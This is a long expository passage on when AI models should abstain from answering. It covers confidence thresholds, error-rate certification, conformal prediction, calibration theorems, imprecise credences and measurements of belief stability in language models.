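Other models might do better. The same training on two thresholds raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.09, again in a single run. Moon also cites work by Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and co-authors in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than models with a threshold applied from outside. This approach could suit an assistant with a single purpose, but anyone who needed several thresholds would have to train several models.

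### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to make the model answer every question and have a program withhold any answer whose estimated probability of being correct is below the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase coverage, regardless of the scoring rule in the prompt. The program still needs good estimates of that probability.

Wang and colleagues used the models' stated confidence to decide when to abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten models still scored below 0, which is what they would have scored by always abstaining, because they overstated their confidence and many wrong answers passed the threshold.

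Applying a cutoff to a model's stated confidence does not always select better answers than prompting the model to decide when to abstain. Zong and colleagues compared their prompt with a cutoff that accepted the same number of answers. The cutoff separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but the prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama 3 8B.

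Moon used P(True) scores after correcting them with questions whose answers were known. The correction was necessary because the uncorrected scores led to an average of −0.40 points per question at a threshold of 0.75.

With corrections based on the same kinds of questions as the test, the program answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 7% for the "I abstain" prompt, and scored 0.13 higher. Most of this gain seems to have come from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear advantage when both methods answered the same number. At 0.75 the difference in score was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 the program scored 0.06 higher.

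This advantage disappeared when Moon used TriviaQA to correct the scores and then tested the program on PopQA. At a threshold of 0.5, the program was no longer better than the "I abstain" prompt. At 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions but got only about 52% of those right, so it did worse than both the prompt and always abstaining. When Moon used PopQA to correct the scores and tested the program on TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the prompt at 0.5.

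The correction keeps the answers in the same order, so the model was no worse at ranking its PopQA answers than before. The cutoff was wrong because the same P(True) can indicate a reliable answer to a trivia question but a much less reliable one about an obscure subject. Using an assistant on a new subject therefore requires more than a handful of new questions with known answers from that subject. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, corrections based on 100 labeled questions gave an average score of −0.04, while 200 gave 0.02 and 2,540 gave 0.04.

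## Can an acceptance threshold come with a guaranteed error rate?

A confidence threshold can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers that pass it. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models, including GPT-5.5, list the information that a question required and rate their confidence in each item from 0 to 1. A model answered only if its average rating reached the threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, 88.5% of the answers were right at a threshold of 0.5 and 89.7% at a threshold of 0.9. Someone who needs 95% of the answers to be right can't tell from these results where to set the threshold.

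Developers can instead choose a threshold by counting errors on labeled questions, whose correct answers they know. This method works with any score, even an uncalibrated one, whereas Chow's rule needs true probabilities.

### Counting errors above a threshold

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold and tests it on a random sample of users' questions. The assistant accepts 59 of its answers, and all 59 are right. If the true error rate among accepted answers were 5% or more, the chance of this result would be at most

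0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The developer can therefore certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the threshold's true error rate were 5% or higher, it would pass the test less than 5% of the time. With 58 answers, that chance could reach 5.1%, which is slightly too high.

The same reasoning allows for some errors. If k of m accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of b that solves

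Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m, and δ is the accepted risk of a false certificate, here 0.05. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. Certifying 5% takes 93 accepted answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. Certifying 1% takes 299 answers without an error. Only accepted answers count, so an assistant that answers a fifth of the questions needs about 295 labeled questions to produce 59 accepted answers.

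Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this bound for classifiers that can abstain. The scores affect the bound only by determining which answers the classifier accepts, so any scores that put the answers in the same order give the same result. If the order is poor, the bound still holds, but the classifier may have to abstain on nearly everything to meet the limit.

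### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes has more chances of getting a lucky pass. Suppose that 20 thresholds all have a true error rate of 5%. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing a test that requires 59 correct answers in a row, so if the tests used separate data, there would be a 63% chance that at least one threshold passed. Tests on the same data overlap, which lowers this chance, but it can still be well above 5%.

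The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit that number by using a binary search over the sorted scores. With 5,000 labeled examples, the search tests 13 thresholds. For δ = 0.05, each threshold would then need 109 accepted answers without an error instead of 59.

They tried the method on a network that sorted photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate no higher than 1%, with 99.9% confidence. On about 5,000 other images, the network answered for 79%, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

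Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a method called fixed sequence testing, which often needs less data. The developer tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. Here is an invented example with an error limit of 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Wrong | Upper limit on error rate (95% confidence) |
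|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 110 | 1 | 4.2% |
| 0.85 | 150 | 2 | 4.1% |
| 0.80 | 190 | 6 | 6.1% |

The developer can use 0.85. With a Bonferroni correction for four thresholds, none of them would pass.

Because fixed sequence testing stops at the first failed test, it doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds. The developer can't certify any threshold whose true error rate is above the limit without certifying the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. The drawback is that one failed test keeps all later thresholds from being tested. If the threshold of 0.95 had accepted only 50 answers, that would have been too few to pass even with no errors, and the developer would have certified nothing.

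### Conformal prediction

Instead of accepting one answer or none, an assistant can accept that the truth is somewhere in a set of answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, makes these sets large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version:

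1. For each of n labeled cases, compute a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
2. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at most q.

Suppose an assistant has identified nine mushrooms whose species are known, and its scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.70, and the set includes every species with a probability of at least 0.30. If the assistant gives a new mushroom 0.55 for chanterelle, 0.35 for false chanterelle and 0.10 for jack-o'-lantern, the set contains chanterelle and false chanterelle.

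The method works because the new mushroom's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has a 0.8 probability of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true species. This assumes only that the ten mushrooms are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The model's probabilities can be badly calibrated or even random, though random ones would make the sets too large to be useful.

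For an error rate of 5%, the formula needs only 19 labeled cases rather than 59, because it guarantees that rate only on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 19 cases, there is about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true error rate is above 5%. With 59 cases and the highest score as q, that chance falls to 4.8%, as in the earlier test. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases. If α is 10%, the sets will then typically contain the true answer between 88% and 92% of the time.

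An assistant that has to name one species could answer only when the set has a single member, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 80 of 100 sets contain the true species and 40 sets have a single member. The 20 sets without the true species could all be among those 40, so half of the assistant's answers could be wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. Each case has a loss, which can't exceed some maximum B and must never rise when the threshold becomes stricter. The procedure picks the most lenient threshold for which

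(total loss on the n labeled cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In effect, the formula assumes that the new case will have the worst possible loss. If we chose the most lenient threshold that keeps the average loss at or below α on all n + 1 cases, including the new one, the new case's expected loss would be at most α, because each case is equally likely to be the new one. The formula's threshold is at least as strict, so the expected loss is also at most α.

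Let the loss be 1 if the assistant accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With 99 labeled questions and a limit of 5%, the assistant may accept at most four wrong answers, since (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05. The limit applies to the share of all questions on which the assistant accepts a wrong answer, so if it accepts answers to only 20% of the questions, a quarter of those answers could still be wrong.

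Limiting the error rate among accepted answers is harder because raising the threshold can increase that rate. If an assistant accepts ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes five correct ones, its error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise in this way, their procedure can produce an expected loss close to the maximum.

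They suggest replacing each case's loss with the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with applying the same correction to the average loss, which is less cautious but has a guarantee only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, showing that the original proof depends on stability. Roughly, this means that a threshold chosen without the new case does as well on it as one chosen with it. A loss that never rises with the threshold guarantees stability, but procedures without such a loss might be stable too. For a simple choice between answering and abstaining, the binomial test avoids the problem because it counts errors among accepted answers directly.

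### Removing unsupported claims

A long answer often mixes true claims with false ones, so an assistant can withhold individual claims instead of the whole answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 split its own answers into separate claims, score each claim, remove those with low scores and merge the rest. The best version scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question.

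Conformal prediction sets the cutoff using the highest score of any unsupported claim in each labeled answer, because a cutoff that removes that claim also removes the answer's other unsupported claims. If the nine numbers from the mushroom example were these highest scores, q would again be 0.70. An assistant that kept only claims scoring above that would give an answer free of unsupported claims with a probability of at least 0.8.

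This limit applies to all the remaining claims together, whereas an ordinary acceptance threshold applies to each claim separately. A user can therefore combine claims from one answer without adding up their uncertainties, but the uncertainties of different answers still add up when the user combines claims from several.

Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims for 50 prompts in each of three datasets. On biographies, removing roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers without an unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80%. On search-engine questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% raised it by a similar amount. They also repeatedly split the data in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The results matched the target on average but had a standard deviation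 of about 9 points, so samples this small give little assurance about any single cutoff.

The guarantee also depends on how "supported" is defined when claims are labeled. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which studies chains of reasoning, points out that Mohri and Hashimoto check each claim against the truth separately. Filtering a mathematical proof this way can keep a true conclusion but remove the step that justified it, leaving a proof that contains no false claims but that the reader can't follow.

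### Separate limits for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A user might ask how long to boil a death cap to make it safe to eat. No amount of boiling makes it safe, so the assistant should correct the question instead of answering it. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether the question has one, and sets a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

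Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The assistant answers only if two scores pass their thresholds. One is the model's confidence in its answer, and the other comes from a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether the question is answerable. The limits were:

- The assistant answers at most 15% of the unanswerable questions.
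- Of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong, the assistant answers at most 50%.

Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data, tested them with exact binomial bounds on another, and measured coverage on a third. The joint confidence level for the two limits was 90%. For each rule that met both limits, the table gives the share of questions the model answered among those it would get right.

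| Model | Answer confidence only | Answerability only | Learned combination of both | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | failed | 88% | failed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 55% | failed | failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 81% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | failed | 35% | failed | 47% |

Using both signals helped Llama considerably, but the percentages are based on only 8 to 17 questions per model (Llama's 75% is 12 out of 16). Wagner says that only the two-threshold rule passes for the 14-billion-parameter model, but in the detailed results the answerability threshold also passes.

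The 50% limit is also much weaker than it may sound, because it caps the share of wrong answers that are accepted rather than the error rate among accepted answers. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right. If 75% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones were accepted, it would meet the limit, but 48% of the accepted answers to these questions would be wrong. No model met a limit below 50%, partly because the tests included only 18 to 23 wrong answers per model. Even if none of 22 wrong answers were accepted, the upper bound on the share accepted would be 13%.

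Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each of four models. The two-threshold rule passed 68 times for Llama and only 18 times for Gemma. When it passed, it seldom exceeded a limit on the remaining questions. The rate was highest for Gemma, where the rule exceeded the limit on wrong answers in 1 of 18 cases.

SelfAware probably makes unanswerable questions too easy to spot. A simple classifier given only the words in each question could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probes. Wagner also used CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on false assumptions. On CREPE, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.73, and confidence in the answer was little better than chance. Four of the five models could still meet a 15% limit on answering questions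 with false assumptions, but they then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

### An average over similar cases

All these guarantees are about averages over cases like those in the labeled sample. Suppose an assistant accepts 100 claims, of which 90 are true with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.6. The expected number of errors is 0.9 + 4 = 4.9, which is within a 5% limit. But if an error is 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold formula requires a credence above 0.95, and the assistant should have withheld the 10 doubtful claims.

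As with calibration, the errors can be concentrated in one group, so prediction sets with a 90% guarantee could miss the truth for the same 10% of people every time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend setting a separate cutoff for each group, using labeled cases from that group. No method can guarantee the error rate for every individual case without further assumptions.

A developer can also set a separate cutoff for each possible answer. If 96% of the mushrooms that users ask about are edible, an assistant that calls every mushroom edible has an error rate of 4%, even though it is wrong about every poisonous one. The developer could instead set the cutoff for "poisonous" using only mushrooms known to be poisonous, so that the prediction set includes "poisonous" for at least 95% of them.

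### When the questions change

The guarantees fail if new questions differ from the labeled ones, as they did when Moon set a cutoff on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. Developers can correct for a shift in the mix of questions if the relation between questions and answers stays the same.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that diagnoses diseases from MRI scans. Half of the labeled scans come from infants, but infants make up only 5% of the patients. Suppose the system is wrong about 2% of infants and 10% of adults. Its error rate is 6% on the labeled scans but 9.6% on the patients. Weighted conformal prediction weights each labeled scan by its age group's share of the patients divided by that group's share of the labeled scans, which is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for an infant and 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for an adult. Using these weights to find the cutoff restores the original guarantee.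 But the developer has to know the share of infants among the patients, and the correction doesn't help if a new disease appears.

If conditions change gradually, the developer can give recent cases more weight. Suppose no event's probability has changed by more than 0.02 since the oldest labeled case. A 90% guarantee then falls to 86% at worst, because the loss is at most twice the weighted average change. In practice, nobody knows exactly how large the change is. Favoring recent cases also discards information. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, even an unlimited record provides only about as much information as 199 equally weighted cases.

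An assistant's own behavior can change the questions people ask it too. If it becomes known for accurate answers about common mushrooms, people may start to ask about rarer ones. If it often abstains, users may learn to rephrase their questions until it answers. The new mix of questions depends on the threshold, so the developer can't calculate the weights before choosing the threshold. Labeling new questions after each change helps, but the next threshold may change the questions again.

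An online rule avoids this problem by adjusting the threshold after every question. To keep wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, for example, it could raise the threshold by 0.0475 whenever the assistant accepts a wrong answer and lower it by 0.0025 otherwise. Each change equals 0.05 × (e − 0.05), where e is 1 for an accepted wrong answer and 0 otherwise. After T questions, the total change is therefore

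0.05 × (number of accepted wrong answers − 0.05T)

If scores never exceed 1, the assistant accepts nothing while the threshold is above 1, so the threshold can't rise above 1.0475. That is 0.5475 above its starting value of 0.5, so the assistant can accept at most 50 + 0.5475 / 0.05 = 60.95 wrong answers in the first 1,000 questions, which rounds down to 60.

This limit holds however the questions arise, even if the assistant's own behavior changes them or somebody chooses them to cause errors. But it requires prompt feedback on every accepted answer, which an assistant rarely gets. It also counts errors as a share of all questions, so if the assistant answered only 100 of the 1,000, up to 60 of those answers could be wrong.

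## Can a coherent and calibrated system still be too confident?

Imagine a forecaster that gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of the days. Its forecasts are coherent and calibrated. But rain follows 80% of the rainy days and only 20% of the dry ones, so 0.5 is too low after a rainy day and too high after a dry one. The forecaster has seen this pattern hundreds of times but doesn't adjust, because its prior credences give zero probability to one day's weather depending on the previous day's. It treats the days like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. After r rainy days out of n, it gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), whatever order the days came in.

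### Dawid's theorem

Dawid, who uses a forecaster like this one as an example, proved in 1982 that every coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes is certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem covers any set of days chosen by a rule, such as all the days with a forecast near 0.3 or all the days after rain, provided the rule uses only information available before the weather on the day in question is known. If the set is infinite, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days shrinking to zero.

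To see why, let the error on a day be the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own credences, the expected error is always zero, because the forecaster would already have adjusted the forecast for any error it could predict. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n). For 10,000 days, the forecaster therefore assigns a probability of at most 1% to an average error of 0.05 or more in either direction.

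To extend this to certainty about the whole future, Dawid divides the error on the nth chosen day by n and adds up the results. The variance of this total never exceeds (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4 = π²/24, or about 0.41. A running total whose expected change is zero at each step and whose variance stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite value with probability 1. The average error therefore shrinks to zero.

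This certainty looks like a fault because no track record, however bad, can reduce it. Suppose a forecaster announces each day a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. If 80 of the first 100 days turn out hotter, the forecaster had given that result a chance of less than one in a billion. It must still give exactly 0.5 to the next day being hotter than the next temperature it announces. Many statisticians accept Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving a credence of 0 to anything possible. Dawid allows exceptions for events that can safely be ignored, such as a dart hitting one exact point, but miscalibration is too common among real forecasters to be ignored.

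The obvious remedy, recalibration, would make the forecaster incoherent. Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%, so the forecaster decides to say 20% next time. It already knew its record when it arrived at 30%, so it would have two credences in the same event on the same evidence. Dawid accepts this incoherence. He thinks forecasters should treat their own credences like a computer program for diagnosing patients, which they would use while it works and replace if its record is poor enough to discredit it. He left open whether a coherent forecaster could take account of its own record so well that it could not possibly be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could.

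In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane found the certainty less alarming. The theorem assumes that the forecaster has decided in advance how to respond to every possible piece of future evidence, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of. No person can do that, so a forecaster surprised by its record may simply have met evidence it hadn't planned for. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite future, but this is less reassuring because the forecaster is also nearly certain about its next 10,000 days.

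The theorem depends on feedback, which assistants seldom get. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines what a coherent forecaster should expect without it. Suppose an assistant gives 0.8 to each of 1,000 answers and thinks it equally likely that 70% or 90% of them are right. Its credences are coherent, since 0.8 is the average of the two, yet it is certain that it is miscalibrated by about 0.1. It can't treat the answers as independent, because learning that one was wrong should lower its credence in each of the others to 0.75. A coherent assistant can therefore doubt its own calibration when it gets no feedback.

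### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, makes a related complaint about agents' confidence that they will learn the truth. An agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually becomes constant. No finite stretch of digits can settle this. Even so, an agent that updates by conditionalization is certain that its credence will converge to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

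Suppose an agent gives 0.5 to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates a sequence of digits. It divides the other 0.5 among the sequences that eventually become constant, which a fair coin has no chance of producing. The first sequence on some list gets 90% of that half, the second gets 9%, and so on. Ten digits that match the first sequence raise the agent's credence in "eventually constant" above 0.99, because a fair coin would produce them only once in 1,024 tries. If each new digit then contradicts the likeliest remaining sequence, it removes at least nine tenths of the probability left on the list, while the coin hypothesis loses only half of its own. Five such digits bring the credence below 0.25. If the digits kept alternating between these two patterns, the agent would keep changing its mind forever.

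The agent's present credence has to equal the average of its possible future credences. So when its credence is 0.99, it can give a fall below 0.25 a probability of at most 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%. It gives two falls from 0.99 to below 0.25 a probability of less than 0.02%, and an endless series of them a probability of zero.

Belot calls an agent open-minded about a claim if, whatever it has seen so far, some further data would bring its credence to at least 0.5 and other data would bring it below 0.5. Any finite run of digits can then be extended to make the agent change its mind once more, and whatever digits follow, that change has still occurred. Belot shows that the sequences on which such an agent wavers forever form a topologically large set. He objects that the agent must nevertheless be certain of succeeding. He doesn't object to the failures themselves, because every open-minded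 method for answering this question fails on a large set.

### How much of the charge remains?

One reply is that topological size is a bad guide to credence. The sequences in which the share of 1s settles form a topologically small set, so anyone who based credences on topological size would have to be nearly certain that the share of heads in a series of coin tosses never settles. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call the standard self-defeating because it demands such extreme credences. The result also depends on the problem. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, though every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

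Adam Elga rejects countable additivity, an assumption of the convergence theorem that extends the rule for adding probabilities from finite to infinite lists of claims. Without it, an agent can give a positive probability to its own failure to converge. Rejecting it has some appeal, since a Dutch book made of finitely many bets supports only the finite rule. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, extend Elga's answer to a stronger version of the charge. But Gong et al. argue that the credences defended in these replies are deceptive, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

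Simon Huttegger keeps the usual axioms. He first argued, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, that the worry largely disappears if convergence means learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the theory, which lets him distinguish infinite hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those it can't. For some of those it can't, the probability that convergence fails is more than infinitesimal, so a coherent agent can admit that it might never learn whether such a hypothesis is true.

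These replies remove most of what is peculiar to Belot's argument, and an assistant will rarely have to judge whether an endless sequence becomes constant. The remaining problem doesn't depend on topology. An agent that starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that it will converge to the truth about the coin. If the coin is fair, the agent will be wrong forever. An agent can also leave the true chances open and still be practically sure to end up convinced of false ones. Belot cites a result by the statistician David Freedman that shows this for processes with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as finding mushrooms when there is no limit to the number of species.

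An agent's certainty that it will be calibrated, or will reach the truth, comes from the same credences whose reliability is in doubt, so that certainty isn't evidence that they are reliable.

### How much evidence lies behind a credence

A credence also may not show how little an agent knows. A credence of 0.5 in heads is reasonable both for an untested coin and for a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. We can represent the difference by describing the agent's opinion about each coin's bias with a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The credence in heads is a/(a + b), and each observed head adds 1 to a while each tail adds 1 to b. Starting with a = b = 1 spreads the agent's credence evenly over every possible bias and gives the same (r + 1)/(n + 2) rule that the rain forecaster used.

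| Coin | Credence in heads | After one more head | After ten more heads | Probability, in advance, of ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 0.5 | 0.667 | 11/12 = 0.917 | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 511/1,012 = 0.505 | 0.001 |

The difference doesn't matter for a single bet on the next toss, because a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.50 with either coin. It does matter for claims about several tosses. An agent with an acceptance threshold of 0.95 should accept that the tested coin won't land heads ten times in a row, but it shouldn't accept the same claim about the untested coin, because its credence in that claim is only 0.909. A system that stored only the two credences of 0.5 and treated the tosses as independent would give both claims a credence of 0.999.

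The difference also affects whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. If the agent can watch one toss before guessing the next, it will guess right two times in three with the untested coin but hardly more than half the time with the tested one. An assistant in doubt about a mushroom should ask for a photograph of the gills if seeing them could change its answer.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Keynes found it hard to say how weight should affect decisions. This may be because weight makes no difference to some decisions and a large difference to others, as the table shows.

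The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined the resilience of a credence as 1 minus the largest change that any evidence from a chosen range could produce. If the range is the results of the next ten tosses, the largest change for the untested coin is 0.917 − 0.5 = 0.417, so the resilience is 0.583. For the tested coin, the resilience is 0.995. Leitgeb's stable beliefs also have to survive new evidence, but he requires only that the credence stay above 0.5, while Skyrms measures the size of the change.

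A credence with more evidential weight is usually more resilient, but not always. Suppose an agent has inspected all 1,000 coins in a box and found that 500 have two heads and 500 have two tails. It then draws one without looking. Its credence of 0.5 in heads rests on plenty of evidence, yet a single toss will move it to 0 or 1. The amount of evidence behind a credence is therefore not a reliable guide to how much the agent's next observation could change it.

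### Imprecise credences

Spreading credence evenly over the possible biases of an untested coin is a definite opinion. It implies, for example, that the chance of ten heads in a row is exactly 1/11. It is also somewhat arbitrary, because ignorance doesn't favor it over spreading credence evenly over the square of the bias, which would give a credence in heads of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Joyce concludes that sparse evidence calls for a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that the credence in heads is a range.

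One such set contains every beta distribution whose parameters initially sum to 2. For the untested coin, the credence in heads then ranges between 0 and 1, and after ten heads it narrows to between 0.83 and 1. For the tested coin, the range is 0.499 to 0.501 beforehand and 0.504 to 0.506 afterwards. The width of the range shows how much evidence the agent has. The set can't contain every beta distribution, because ten heads would barely change some of them and the range would stay as wide as before.

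Elga objects that an agent with imprecise credences can turn down a sure gain. He imagines two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent that takes both is certain to gain $5. For an agent with a precise credence c, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25c dollars, which is positive when c is below 0.6, and bet B has an expected value of 25c − 10 dollars, which is positive when c is above 0.4. At least one bet therefore has a positive expected value for any precise credence. If the agent's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value for some credences in the range and a negative one for others, so the agent seems free to refuse both.

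Defenders can reply that the agent should choose a plan for the whole sequence. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every distribution in its set, so it won't plan to refuse both. Elga answers that once the agent has refused bet A, its prospects with bet B are the same as if nobody had offered A, and it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should oblige it to accept B. Another option is to use a single number from the range for betting and keep the range for deciding when to look for more evidence. With the midpoint, 0.45, the agent takes both bets. This approach gives up the idea that imprecise credences should guide every choice, but it seems best for an assistant that has to act. A precise beta distribution would also record the evidence and avoid Elga's problem, though its starting point would be arbitrary.

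In response to Belot's charge, Weatherson has argued that an agent with imprecise credences doesn't have to be certain that it will converge to the truth.

### Measuring stability in language models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure something similar inside language models. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all released between February 2024 and March 2025, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, on which a model ought to suspend judgment.

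A probe trained on each model's activations gave every statement three probabilities, for being true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues counted a statement as a belief if "true" was the most likely of the three, and as a disbelief if "false" was. The model's threshold was the lowest probability of truth among its beliefs. This threshold was between 0.36 and 0.56, depending on the model and subject. To test a belief P, they took every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve and applied a second probe to the sentence "Given x, P." The stability of P is the share of these statements that leave its probability above the threshold.

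That was the typical average for beliefs about cities, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The rest was not just noise, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. A shared quirk of the statements or the probes could also produce that pattern, however.

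The probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" were almost never exactly coherent. In no combination of model and subject did more than 0.21% of the tested pairs meet all four conditions. This is less serious than it sounds, because probabilities estimated by separate probes will seldom fit together exactly, and the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. The conditions also come from a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is true only if P is true, so its probability of truth can't exceed that of P. Under ordinary conditional probability, good evidence often makes a claim more likely. A system that raised its credence in "chanterelle" from 0.6 to 0.9 on learning that a mushroom smells of apricots would be reasoning well, even though those two numbers would break the rule if it applied to them.

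Dies and colleagues then checked whether stability predicts behavior. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and challenged the answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" They measured the average size of the change in the probability of the model's original answer from one round to the next. If that probability went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85, then to 0.70, the average would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10.

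The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that became surer of its answer would also score as less steady.

Another weakness of the method as a test of resilience is that most of the statements it uses have no bearing on the belief. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway, so a drop in probability shows that the model, or the probe, is sensitive to irrelevant text, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a good reason for doubt. High stability is also not good in itself, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge, because a false belief that withstood all counterevidence would be perfectly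 stable.

### What a threshold cannot detect

Suppose an assistant has checked 8 claims about mushrooms from one source and found them all correct. The (r + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives the source's next claim a credence of 9/10 = 0.9. Another source was right 899 times out of 998, so its next claim gets 900/1,000, also 0.9. With a threshold of 0.85, the assistant accepts the next claim from either source. For one decision that can't wait, it is correct to treat them the same. But if the next two claims from each source turn out to be wrong, the credence falls to 9/12 = 0.75 for the first source and only to about 0.898 for the second. An assistant that stored both claims as "accepted at 0.9" couldn't tell which one to recheck.

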